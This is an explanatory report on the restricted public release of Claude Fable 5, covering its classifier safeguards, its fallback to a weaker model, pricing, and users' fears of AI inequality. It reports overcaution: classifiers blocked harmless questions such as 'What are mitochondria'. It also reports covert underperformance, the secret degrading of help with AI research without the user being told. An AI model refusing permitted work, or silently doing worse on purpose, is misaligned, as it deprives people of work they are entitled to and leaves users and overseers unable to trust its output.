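# Claude Fable 5's Guardrails and the Fear of a Permanent AI Underclass

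## What Claude Fable 5 was and who could use it

Claude Fable 5 is a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text and computer code. The American company Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, and it was the first model from the company's most capable tier that the general public could use. On some subjects, chiefly computer security and biology, a weaker model answered in its place, though a small number of vetted organisations got the same model without some of these restrictions. It also cost twice as much as the best model Anthropic had previously sold to the public. Some users saw the restrictions and the price as the beginnings of a "permanent underclass", a group shut out of AI's gains that can never catch up. How seriously to take that fear depends partly on who got which version and on what terms, which people who raise it tend to leave out.

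A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model loses the label as better ones arrive. AI companies measure and bill use in *tokens*, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one. They charge separately for input tokens (what the customer sends) and output tokens (what the model writes). Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a customer who sent it 100,000 tokens of documents and got back a 10,000-token answer paid $1.50. Subscribers normally pay a flat fee instead, for a plan with a *usage limit*, the amount of use included in a given period. They can also buy *usage credits*, which cover pay-as-you-go use on top of the subscription.

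The restrictions rely mainly on *classifiers*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these as smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block the main model from responding when something looks harmful. Anthropic calls all such measures "safeguards", including training the model to decline dangerous requests. The press mostly calls them "guardrails".

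### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic sells its Claude models in tiers, and at the start of 2026 the top tier on public sale was Opus. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that a data leak in March revealed a stronger model. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced it as Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

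Patching a software flaw takes the same skill as exploiting it, so Anthropic chose to give defenders a head start. It kept Mythos Preview off general sale and set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so they could search their own systems for flaws. Eleven outside partners joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

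According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations on 2 June to the roughly 50 it had started with, which still limited access to about 200 worldwide. The original group had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The new organisations came from 15 countries and from industries such as power, healthcare and communications, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

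In April, Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, a decision that news reports usually summed up as "too dangerous to release". But Anthropic also said that it eventually wanted its users to be able to deploy models of this class at scale, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It intended to try those safeguards first on a less risky Opus model. A public release of some kind was therefore always the plan, and *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, from Axios, points out that it came less than three months later.

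### One model in two forms

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. They are the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report of test results that accompanies a major release, describes them as two configurations with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its abilities). A spokesperson told Semafor that the difference was "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow."

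Fable 5's new classifiers covered four subjects. Anthropic named three in the launch announcement: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. The system card added a fourth, work that would speed up the development of other companies' frontier models, such as building the systems for training one. When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, the request went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user was notified. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*. By its early count, fewer than 5% of sessions involved one, though that figure is an average over all users, whether or not they work in the covered subjects.

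The access tiers at launch looked like this:

| Who | Which form | Blocked topics | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers on Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans | Fable 5 | Cybersecurity; most biology and chemistry; distillation; frontier AI development | No extra cost through 22 June, usage credits from 23 June |
| Developers and companies paying by the token | Fable 5 | The same four | Full access from 9 June at $10 and $50 per million input and output tokens |
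| Project Glasswing partners and other existing Mythos Preview users | Mythos 5 | As for Fable 5, but without the cybersecurity block | Selection by Anthropic, in consultation with the US government; same token prices |
| A small number of life-science researchers (planned, not yet open) | The same model under a separate programme | As for Fable 5, but without the biology and chemistry block | Vetting through a trusted access programme |

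"General use" meant use by paying customers, as the plans in Anthropic's announcement did not include Claude's free plan. Even vetted customers did not get a model with everything unlocked. Anthropic removed only the blocks that interfered with a given group's work, so a biologist in the planned programme would still run into the cybersecurity classifiers. Organisations outside Glasswing could hope for a broader trusted access programme (one that gives vetted people or organisations a model with fewer safeguards), but Dianne Penn, an Anthropic head of product management, told Axios that there was no clear timeline.

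Anthropic required all traffic on the new models to be kept for 30 days on every tier, including traffic from business customers. It said it needed the data to catch attacks spread over many requests and would not use it to train new models.

### Why Anthropic split the model

Anthropic's basic reason for both main blocks was that a question useful to a professional can be just as useful to an attacker. On cybersecurity, this continued the April argument. The model could find flaws, write code to exploit them, and carry out the other stages of an attack, from scouting a network to moving through it, so Anthropic blocked offensive work in general.

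Anthropic was less sure where the danger began in biology. Its earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and it no longer trusted that to be enough. It concluded in the system card that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, which a model meets if it can stand in for the scarce experts such a project would need. But it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than with earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 could likely speed up a well-resourced team of experts. Falling back to Opus 4.8 on most of biology and chemistry is a blunt way to deal with that worry. Anthropic more or less conceded this when it said that it had wanted to release Fable 5 soon, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and meant to narrow them later.

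The other two blocks are less clearly meant only to protect the public. Anthropic argued that a rival who copied the model's abilities, or used it to build a new frontier model, might release the result without adequate safeguards. That is a real concern, but both blocks also protect Anthropic from competitors, and its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models.

Penn told Nolan that Anthropic was releasing Fable 5 now because it felt more confident in its guardrails. Nolan also noted that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier, which a sceptic might see as another reason for the timing.

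The subscription terms had a different cause, computing capacity. Anthropic expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict", so it planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions at no extra cost only from 9 June through 22 June. From 23 June, subscribers would need usage credits to keep using it. Anthropic would extend the free period if capacity allowed, and it aimed eventually to restore Fable 5 as a standard part of subscriptions. Customers who paid by the token faced no such cut-off, presumably because each extra request from them brings in extra money and a subscriber's does not. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, also attributed the original plan to worries about capacity.

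Access to Fable 5 was rationed in two ways, and complaints about the model often concern one or the other. The first was by topic. Unless they had been vetted, users who asked about blocked, dangerous subjects got Opus 4.8 instead, regardless of what they paid. The second was through the subscription terms, which applied whatever the subject and from 23 June would have divided users by whether they could pay for credits.

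Subscribers never got their full two weeks. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and the company disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

### What the model could do

Anthropic's claims for the model help explain why people minded losing it. The most striking claim about ordinary commercial work came from Stripe, a payments company with early access. Stripe reported that Fable 5 had carried out a migration, a change made consistently throughout a body of code, across 50 million lines in a single day, and estimated that a team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. This is one customer's estimate, published by the company selling the model. It also compares Fable 5 only with manual work, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a Stripe engineer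 would have kept if left with Opus 4.8.

In a more careful test described in the system card, Anthropic paired each of six PhD-level biologists with a partner skilled in using AI. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered version of the fungus that causes rice blast. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, two of them world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that plans like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. Six teams is a tiny sample, and the time saved is an informed guess. But if the result is even roughly right, access to the model was about as useful in this exercise as years of specialist training.

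Those teams were using Mythos 5, as were Anthropic's own protein designers, who the company says sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. A Fable 5 subscriber who asked the same questions, or others about biology, would mostly have got answers from Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best model. On subjects that didn't trigger the classifiers, Anthropic found Fable 5's scores broadly comparable to those of Mythos 5, so a programmer or financial analyst with a subscription was using very nearly the best model Anthropic had, at least while the free period lasted.

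### From April to November 2026

Fable 5.1 succeeded Fable 5 in September, with safeguards that interrupted users less often, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic kept the division into two forms, offering Fable to all users and Mythos to organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

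- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- **2 June:** Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations.
- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners.
- **11 June:** Anthropic revises the safeguard on frontier AI development so that it, too, falls back to an Opus model.
- **12 June:** The US government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone.
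- **26 June:** The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- **30 June:** The government lifts its export controls on Fable 5.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide, with new limits for subscribers.
- **20 July:** Fable 5 becomes a lasting part of the Max and Team Premium plans, under terms that Willison quoted; Pro and Team Standard users still need credits.
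- **1 September:** Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.
- **6 October:** Anthropic begins moving Glasswing members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access.
- **9 November:** Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 at a lower price.

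## What early users and reporters said

Two phrases from launch week, "preview of AI inequality" and "permanent underclass", came to stand for the fears about Fable 5. Reporters took each from a single social media post. One post was an objection to Anthropic choosing whom to trust with its full model, and the other was about money.

### The posts behind the headlines

TechRadar put the inequality phrase in a headline on 10 June, less than a day after the launch, and attributed it to "early users". The article, Barlow's *‘Releasing a model this capable comes with risks’* (2026), quotes one such user, who complained on Reddit that Anthropic was keeping its best cybersecurity help for trusted institutions. It also calls the initial reception positive, which the headline doesn't suggest. Nerdschalk's *Fable 5 Samples, Comparison, Reviews and Opinions*, a round-up of launch-week reactions, gives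 a longer version of the remark, that the release felt "less like a model launch and more like a preview of AI inequality". It describes the post as widely upvoted but gives no count, and upvotes don't show which part of a post readers agreed with.

Also on 10 June, Gizmodo published *Anthropic’s Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass’*. Its source for the phrase was an X user who had written the night before that the underclass "everyone keeps tweeting about has a start date now: June 23". That was the day subscribers were due to start paying for Fable 5 with usage credits. The headline attributes the fears to the safeguards, but Anthropic had no plans to change them on 23 June. The body of the article is more careful and ties the underclass to the coming price change.

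At least one person applied the word "underclass" to the safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's long collection of users' reactions, quotes Brian Heligman asking, "Is this the underclass?" Heligman's saved Claude history contained so much biotechnology that the classifiers kept handing the conversation to Opus 4.8, and paying more would not have prevented this. It happened even when Heligman asked whether the model would answer any questions at all.

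It is hard to say how seriously people meant any of this. Pulsar, a company that analyses social media, studied how people used the phrase "permanent underclass" in 2026. According to its *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?*, Anthropic made up nearly 26% of all mentions of companies and people in the conversation, and the keyword "fable" came up 972 times, though Pulsar gives no total for comparison. Pulsar also found that much of the conversation was joking or ironic, that some of it concerned mortgages, and that some came from people promoting cryptocurrencies. People usually applied the phrase to themselves, often to show that they were in on the joke. The X user who mentioned a start date may have been frightened or may only have been joking about a bill.

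Posts like these are decent evidence that people had particular grievances on 9 and 10 June and of how they framed them, but poor evidence of how common those grievances were. Someone whose work the classifiers have just interrupted has more reason to post than someone who had no trouble, and reporters then pick the most quotable complaint. The X user was in no better position than anyone else to know whether a permanent underclass will form.

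### Praise for the model

The reactions in Mowshowitz's collection are mostly admiring, often from the same people who complained about the classifiers. One user called Fable 5 the smartest model ever but also complained that the "prehistoric" Opus 4.8 took over whenever a request seemed even slightly improper. The economist Joshua Gans compared earlier models to enthusiastic but slightly incompetent PhD students, and Fable 5 to a future Nobel laureate still working on a PhD.

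*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026, Fortune) reports similar praise from Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school. Mollick found the model beat nearly every other public model by a considerable margin. Andrej Karpathy, a founder of OpenAI, called the model a step change and its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", but he had joined Anthropic the month before and wasn't a neutral judge. Willison thought the model "feels big", both in how much knowledge it contained and in how slow and expensive it was.

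The programmer known as Taelin admired Fable 5's work but worried that AI would lead to inequality. Taelin had been trying to speed up HVM5, a system for running programs. A group of 32 GPT-5 agents, working for about 20 hours each, had at best doubled its speed and left the code worse. Opus 4.8 then spent eight hours on a simplified version and gained between 6% and 34% on most tests. Fable 5 took two hours, sped up one test by 1,770% and averaged a 22% gain overall. It also found a subtle bug that Taelin had written and not noticed. The result was provisional because Taelin had not finished checking the new code. In the post announcing it, Taelin also called inequality the most realistic way for AI to go terribly wrong, and the one that seemed to concern Anthropic least. Taelin praised OpenAI for promising "personal AGI for everyone" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means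 AI that can match people at most intellectual work).

Taelin was an unusually demanding user. Dan Shipper and Katie Parrott of the technology publication Every, whose review Mowshowitz quotes, found that people already very skilled with AI thought Fable 5 transformed their hardest tasks, while less experienced users struggled to find a use for it. If that was typical, losing the model would at first have made little difference to many subscribers, and the people it affected most were the most likely to be posting about it.

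### Four complaints under two phrases

Users had at least four distinct grievances in launch week, and "inequality" and "underclass" covered all of them.

The jokes were most often about harmless questions that the classifiers blocked. Derya Unutmaz, a doctor, reported that the word "cancer" was enough to trigger a block. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher, lost Fable 5 over a paper on the ethics of spreading life through space, apparently because it mentioned bacterial spores. The economist Robin Hanson set off a classifier by asking why anyone would expect salaried government employees to be loyal to voters. Another user generally couldn't ask about nutrition or prepare for a doctor's appointment. These anecdotes don't show how often this happened, and Mowshowitz himself rarely ran into the classifiers. The blocks also had little to do with wealth, since the classifiers blocked a rich biologist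 as readily as a poor one and only Anthropic's vetting could lift the block.

Users also disagreed about the usage limits. One Reddit user on the $200-a-month Max plan reported that the usage meter rose by about 2% a minute, which would use up the allowance in 50 minutes. The same person had never come close to the limit when doing similar work with Opus 4.8. Jeff Ketchersid, on what appears to be the same plan, told Mowshowitz's readers that the limits were "quite generous" and that he had used Claude more than ever without reaching them. The two were presumably giving the model very different amounts of work. Gizmodo connected the complaints about blocking and cost, pointing out that a harmless prompt still used up tokens when a classifier rejected it.

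The Reddit user in Barlow's article had a third complaint, that Anthropic gave selected institutions something better. Gizmodo found the same resentment of Project Glasswing, which some people saw as a preview of a future in which a few "uber-wealthy organizations" have the best AI and everyone else gets a watered-down version. The complaint is partly unfair, since the partners included the Linux Foundation and Mythos 5 cost no more per token than Fable 5. Anthropic also reported in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. But an organisation couldn't simply decide to join, and most of the partners were large.

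Tom's Guide's *Claude Fable 5 is here* called this division the real news. AI companies had usually released one model and adjusted its safety filters, whereas Anthropic had explicitly separated what the public got from what trusted organisations got. Tom's Guide expected more models to arrive in two forms, and Anthropic's next two did. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, also saw a change in how access to frontier AI works. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert found it frustrating that Anthropic openly blocked cybersecurity and biology, but accepted that it was within its rights to do so. Lambert did not accept a hidden limit on AI research, which Anthropic made visible within two days.

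The last complaint is a forecast that the gap between people with the best models and people without them will grow with every new release. People who believe this may continue to do so even if Anthropic narrows its classifiers, cuts its prices or vets more organisations.

### The argument for a widening gap

Gizmodo gave the fullest account of this forecast, as a concern that was going around and not as its own view. Laid out step by step, it goes something like this:

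1. The best model costs more than some developers and companies can pay, so they make do with cheaper, weaker ones.
2. People with the best model get more done than people without it.
3. When a better model comes out, the same people can't afford that one either.
4. The advantage grows as the models improve, so the gap widens as fast as the technology does, perhaps exponentially.
5. Those who fall behind never catch up.

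Gizmodo didn't spell out the last step, but an underclass isn't permanent without it.

Step 4 needs more support, because rapid progress in the best models doesn't by itself widen the gap if the cheaper models are improving too. Suppose a developer with the best model finishes four projects a month, and a rival with a cheaper one finishes two. If better models later make both of them ten times as productive, they will finish 40 and 20. The difference has grown from two projects to 20, but the first developer still finishes twice as many. If they are competing for the same clients, the ratio is probably what matters. It will grow only if the leaders can use their lead to get further ahead.

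Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, suggested one way this could happen. In a post quoted by Goldman, he argued that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier AI research while trying to stop others from doing so, which would increase the imbalance of power. That would create a feedback loop, because a better model would help its owner build the next one sooner. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, added that concentrating these abilities would slow down science, including work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. But Howard's argument is about the balance of power between AI companies, and neither he nor Gizmodo explained how it would extend to an ordinary developer who can't afford usage credits.

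Some users doubted that the lead was so large. In *Dr. Fable or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Mythos*, a thread on a forum for users of business software, one contributor predicted that "most of us plebs" would be stuck with Opus or with models running on their own machines. The prediction resembles the fear of an underclass, but the reasoning counts against it, because the contributor thought that prices were rising faster than quality. The contributor said that Fable 5 needed less steering, but that planning a job with Opus 4.8 and carrying it out with an older Opus model could give the same result for fewer tokens. This is one person's impression of one kind of work, and Taelin's experience was nearly the opposite. If it holds for most office work, though, steps 2 and 4 become much weaker.

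### From "all you can use" to "all you can afford"

Concerns about price predated Fable 5. In April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reported that access to the best AI was fragmenting as companies put advanced abilities behind more expensive plans, per-token pricing and experimental programmes. It warned of a divide between people who could pay the highest prices and those who could not. Anthropic had recently moved its large business customers to usage-based pricing.

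In June, Fast Company Middle East's *Anthropic’s new AI model is powerful, dazzling—and about to get really expensive* described the same shift as one from "all you can use" to "all you can afford". Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, AI companies had offered their best models for a flat fee of $20 a month or more. Most subscribers never hit their limits, and many heavy users got more computing than they paid for. Flat fees became harder to sustain once people began using AI as an agent, which can work on one task for hours and costs far more to run than a chatbot. Google had just tied its Gemini limits to computing use, GitHub had cut its usage limits, and OpenAI had ended a months-long trial of higher ones. This suggests that Anthropic's plan for 23 June had more to do with the cost of running agents than with anything specific to Anthropic.

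Fast Company Middle East expected Fable 5 to "disappear from most people's budgets" after 22 June. That was plausible for heavy users on modest plans. But the end of the flat fee doesn't divide users neatly into rich and poor. A person with an occasional hard question could pay for just that question. Paying by use hurts the people who used the model most under the flat fee, and many of them are professionals who may be able to pass the cost on to a client or an employer.

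Two newsletter essays went further and described whole classes of users. In *AI inequality*, adlrocha argued that people who had once been "GPU-poor" (short of the chips needed to train and run AI) were becoming "token-poor". The essay described three tiers. Researchers inside the major labs are at the top, with access to the unrestricted models. In the middle are professionals and companies who can pay for tokens, expensive subscriptions or a computer that can run capable open-weight models (ones anyone can download). Such computers start at about $2,000. Everyone else is at the bottom. A software engineer in London can afford the computer, but adlrocha noted that a researcher in Lagos or Bogotá often can't. Workers whose wages are already falling behind prices are also the least likely to have tools that could help them adapt.

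This is a better account of inequality than either headline, since it includes people who could never have afforded a Claude subscription. It is less convincing about permanence. The essay's author, adlrocha, calls the tiers structural rather than temporary, but also says that open models and cheaper cloud computing have considerably narrowed the old gap in chips. Adlrocha expects restriction to speed up the alternatives again, but doesn't know whether open models could close the gap fast enough. The essay is also wrong that Anthropic would train on every Fable user's data, which Anthropic had ruled out.

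adlrocha also made a pointed comparison with an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had argued that people facing government action should have AI at least as capable as the government's, since a large difference in capability is a difference in power. adlrocha replied that Anthropic did not apply this principle to its own customers, who got a restricted model while approved partners and Anthropic's own researchers did not. The parallel is fair as far as it goes, though a government can imprison people and a Glasswing partner can't.

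Berjikly's *Superintelligence, Sold Separately*, written about a day after the launch, focused more on workplaces. A two-person start-up and a giant company once used the same word processor and customer database, but now, Berjikly wrote, the level of intelligence you can access "depends on who you are". Good engineers might leave employers who won't pay for the best models, and candidates might start asking in interviews which models they would get. Within a company, engineering and sales might get the newest model while the lawyers get last year's.

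Berjikly overstated the case in claiming that this was happening for the first time in the history of software. Companies have long sold better software to customers who pay more, and Axios had described the same thing in AI two months earlier. Berjikly also expected finance departments to have more say in the matter than AI labs, so "who you are" mostly means who you work for. Berjikly had hit the safeguards several times in a day of ordinary work, but gave Anthropic credit for its caution and thought that uneven access would create openings for stubborn people.

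### Replies at the time

Gizmodo offered a less sinister explanation, that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. It thought capacity had likely mattered at least as much as safety in how Anthropic rolled out the Mythos models. A sudden rush of developers building whole websites with Fable 5 could have overwhelmed the company, so it made sense to meter their use.

A shortage of computing capacity explains the subscription terms well, and Anthropic gave capacity as the reason. It may also help explain why Anthropic kept Mythos Preview to so few organisations in April. It doesn't explain why Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had different safeguards, because lifting a cybersecurity block for a customer who is already using the model takes little or no extra hardware. So the shortage is an answer to the X user's point about the start date, but not to the Reddit user's objection to trusted institutions.

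Gizmodo also quoted a Reddit user who defended the price. The user wrote that giving everyone unlimited use of the most expensive model made about as much sense as giving airline members "unlimited private jet flights". The comparison is a good response to anyone who felt entitled to Fable 5 for a flat fee, although subscribers had usage limits and nobody was offering them unlimited use. It is less reassuring to people worried about a widening gap, because a private jet gets its passenger there sooner but doesn't do the passenger's work. If Fable 5 helps its users earn more and they spend the extra on still better models, others could fall further behind even if the current price is fair.

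Mowshowitz made a similar defence of the safeguards. He argued that a user whom the classifiers sent to Opus 4.8 still had one of the two best models outside the Mythos class, which is what that user would have had if Anthropic had never released Fable 5. This is right about what the user can do, but it leaves out the user's standing relative to others, which is what "underclass" describes. A biotechnology company that only has Opus 4.8 is no worse off than it was in May, unless a competitor gets into the trusted access programme.

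Competition also limits what one company's restrictions can do. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reported that OpenAI's share of usage had grown relative to Anthropic's the day before, despite the launch. Several of the firm's heaviest users had run into senseless refusals, tried OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and ended up preferring it to Opus 4.8. These users had an alternative, which people in an underclass would lack. One day's figures are weak evidence, though, and if Fable 5 was as far ahead as its admirers thought, Codex was no replacement for it.

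Anthropic responded to complaints about price by saying the change would be temporary. Amol Avasare, the company's head of growth, wrote on X that "we're sprinting as hard as we can at this" but couldn't promise a date. When 23 June came, nobody could use Fable 5 because it was still offline. Willison attributed its lasting inclusion in the more expensive plans, from 20 July, to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Under Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Pro subscribers also need usage credits for Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The divide between paying customers that the X user had joked about appeared about four weeks late, between the more expensive plans and the cheaper ones.

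## What the guardrails blocked

Complaints during launch week showed that Fable 5's classifiers blocked some harmless questions, but not how often this happened or whether the same people were blocked repeatedly. Whether the same people are affected matters more for the fear of an underclass, because occasional blocks for everyone are a nuisance, while people who are blocked every day have in effect lost the model, however much they pay for it.

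### From request to answer

At launch, a request went through roughly these steps:

1. The user sends a request.
2. Before it gets to Fable 5, the classifiers read it and judge whether it falls within a blocked subject.
3. If they flag nothing, Fable 5 answers. The classifiers check the answer too, because an innocent-looking question can lead to a dangerous reply.
4. If they flag something, Fable 5 doesn't respond. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and a notice tells the user about the switch.

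Step 2 relies on written rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls the biology classifier's rules its "constitution", which sets out which content to block and which to allow. Anthropic trains the classifier on examples based on these rules. The classifier learns to tell examples of blocked content from examples of allowed content, much as an email filter learns to recognise spam. It doesn't look anything up when a request arrives, and it can get a case wrong even when the rules are clear.

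The API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the model, refused flagged requests unless the developer had turned on the fallback, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. API customers still have to configure the fallback themselves, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the current model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, fell back automatically, but it recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had produced the answer.

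Classifiers can block harmless requests or miss dangerous ones. Anthropic prefers the first mistake, so it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, a band it calls the *safety margin*. As an invented example, suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100, and 10 requests in 10,000 are dangerous. With the cut-off at 70, it might catch 8 of the 10 and block 20 harmless requests. With the cut-off at 30, it might catch all 10 but block 400 harmless ones. In general, nearly everything in the extra band is harmless because harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones.

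Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It went further on biology, launching with "almost all biology queries blocked". It estimated that narrowing the classifier first would have delayed the release of the whole model by weeks or months.

A better classifier solves only part of the problem, because the same request can be useful or dangerous. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic calls such work *dual-use* and blocks it on purpose. The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", so blocking a virologist's legitimate dual-use question doesn't count as one, and Anthropic would still send that question to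 Opus even if its false-positive rate were zero.

The broad blocks worked as Anthropic intended, at least against people who weren't trying to get around them. When Anthropic ran its offensive hacking tests with the classifiers on and the fallback off, Fable 5 made no progress on any task.

### How often it happened

At launch, Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. If each session had an independent 5% chance of a fallback, about 64% of users would have at least one in 20 sessions (1 − 0.95^20). Someone who opens Claude every working day reaches 20 sessions in about a month.

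The calculation assumes that sessions are independent, but they aren't, because people ask about similar things from day to day. Suppose 4% of sessions belong to biologists and security workers, who get a fallback in 80% of them, and everyone else gets one in just under 2%. The average is still 5%, so Anthropic's figure fits this case as well as it fits the first. But an ordinary user now has a little under a one-in-three chance of at least one fallback in 20 sessions, while a specialist has only a 4% chance of getting through two sessions without one.

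Specialists' reports look more like the second. Silicon Canals describes a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, who set off the classifier in Claude Code on essentially the first turn of new sessions. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports complaints from security researchers that tasks as simple as analysing code set off the blocks. Neither report gives a block rate for a whole profession, but a classifier that blocks almost all biology will block most of a biologist's work.

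Silicon Canals reports that when The Verge and Business Insider tested Fable 5, its classifiers rerouted "What are mitochondria" and questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer to Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after the launch. Fable 5 was answering it normally by the time the article came out.

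That makes five subjects, which the testers presumably picked because a block would look silly. These examples can't establish how often ordinary users were blocked, but they do show that the biology classifier reacted to a question's subject and hardly at all to its danger. Given what Anthropic later wrote about blocking almost all biology, the mitochondria question was probably blocked because of the safety margin set at launch, rather than a malfunction.

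Better evidence comes from organisations that ran Fable 5 through large sets of standard tasks in June, before it went offline. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects their results:

| Tester | Material | Share refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Intelligence Index, a composite of 10 tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Artificial Analysis | Humanity's Last Exam, hard questions from many disciplines | 9% of questions |
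| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

None of these tests is a sample of what people really ask, and tests for AI models contain far more hard science than most people's work does. But these are independent of Anthropic. The same classifiers blocked about one task in twelve in a general mixture and nearly everything in the two subjects they targeted.

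Vals AI also scored the model in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once counting every blocked question as wrong. On its overall index of economically useful tasks, the stricter count lowered the score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A blocked question lowers the score only if Opus 4.8 got it right, so the classifiers must have blocked more than a third of the set. Opus 4.8 evidently answered most of those questions correctly, which is some comfort for scientists, although their research questions, unlike exam questions, don't have known answers.

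Anthropic's rules also kept some testers away. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions for 30 days.

### The hidden limit on AI research

Users could see these blocks, but one safeguard in the launch version was invisible by design. Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of a 319-page system card that Fable 5 would give weaker help with frontier AI development without telling the user. This covered building training systems and designing AI chips.

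In these cases, Fable 5 was to keep answering, with no fallback, while Anthropic made its answers less effective. Anthropic could alter the prompt before it reached the model, or use *steering vectors*, which are numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. It could also use light retraining that changes only a small part of the model.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for nearly all of the affected requests, the limit would have applied to roughly 30% or more of what they sent. They were probably heavier users than average, which would lower that share. Even so, a group that builds models could have been getting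 deliberately poor answers every day.

Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher who had accepted the visible blocks, made the fullest objection. He argued in Interconnects that a model which gets less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned AI". He worried that a company that accepts this could next have a model silently manipulate a workplace that it considers unsafe, though he stressed that Anthropic had not done this. He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier, as it did for biology. Since it hadn't, he thought the measure looked more like a way to protect its lead than a way to improve safety, and he could no longer trust the best model in the world in his own field.

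Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" in a post that Goldman quoted. He wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. His complaint is that the policy damages other people's safety work. If one company passes off a commercial restriction as a safety measure, the public has a reason to doubt later ones, even genuine ones.

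Understanding AI reports that critics also worried about the practical effect on academic researchers who test models or study AI in the public interest. If Fable 5 wrote bad training code, these researchers could not tell whether the model was incapable or Anthropic had handicapped it.

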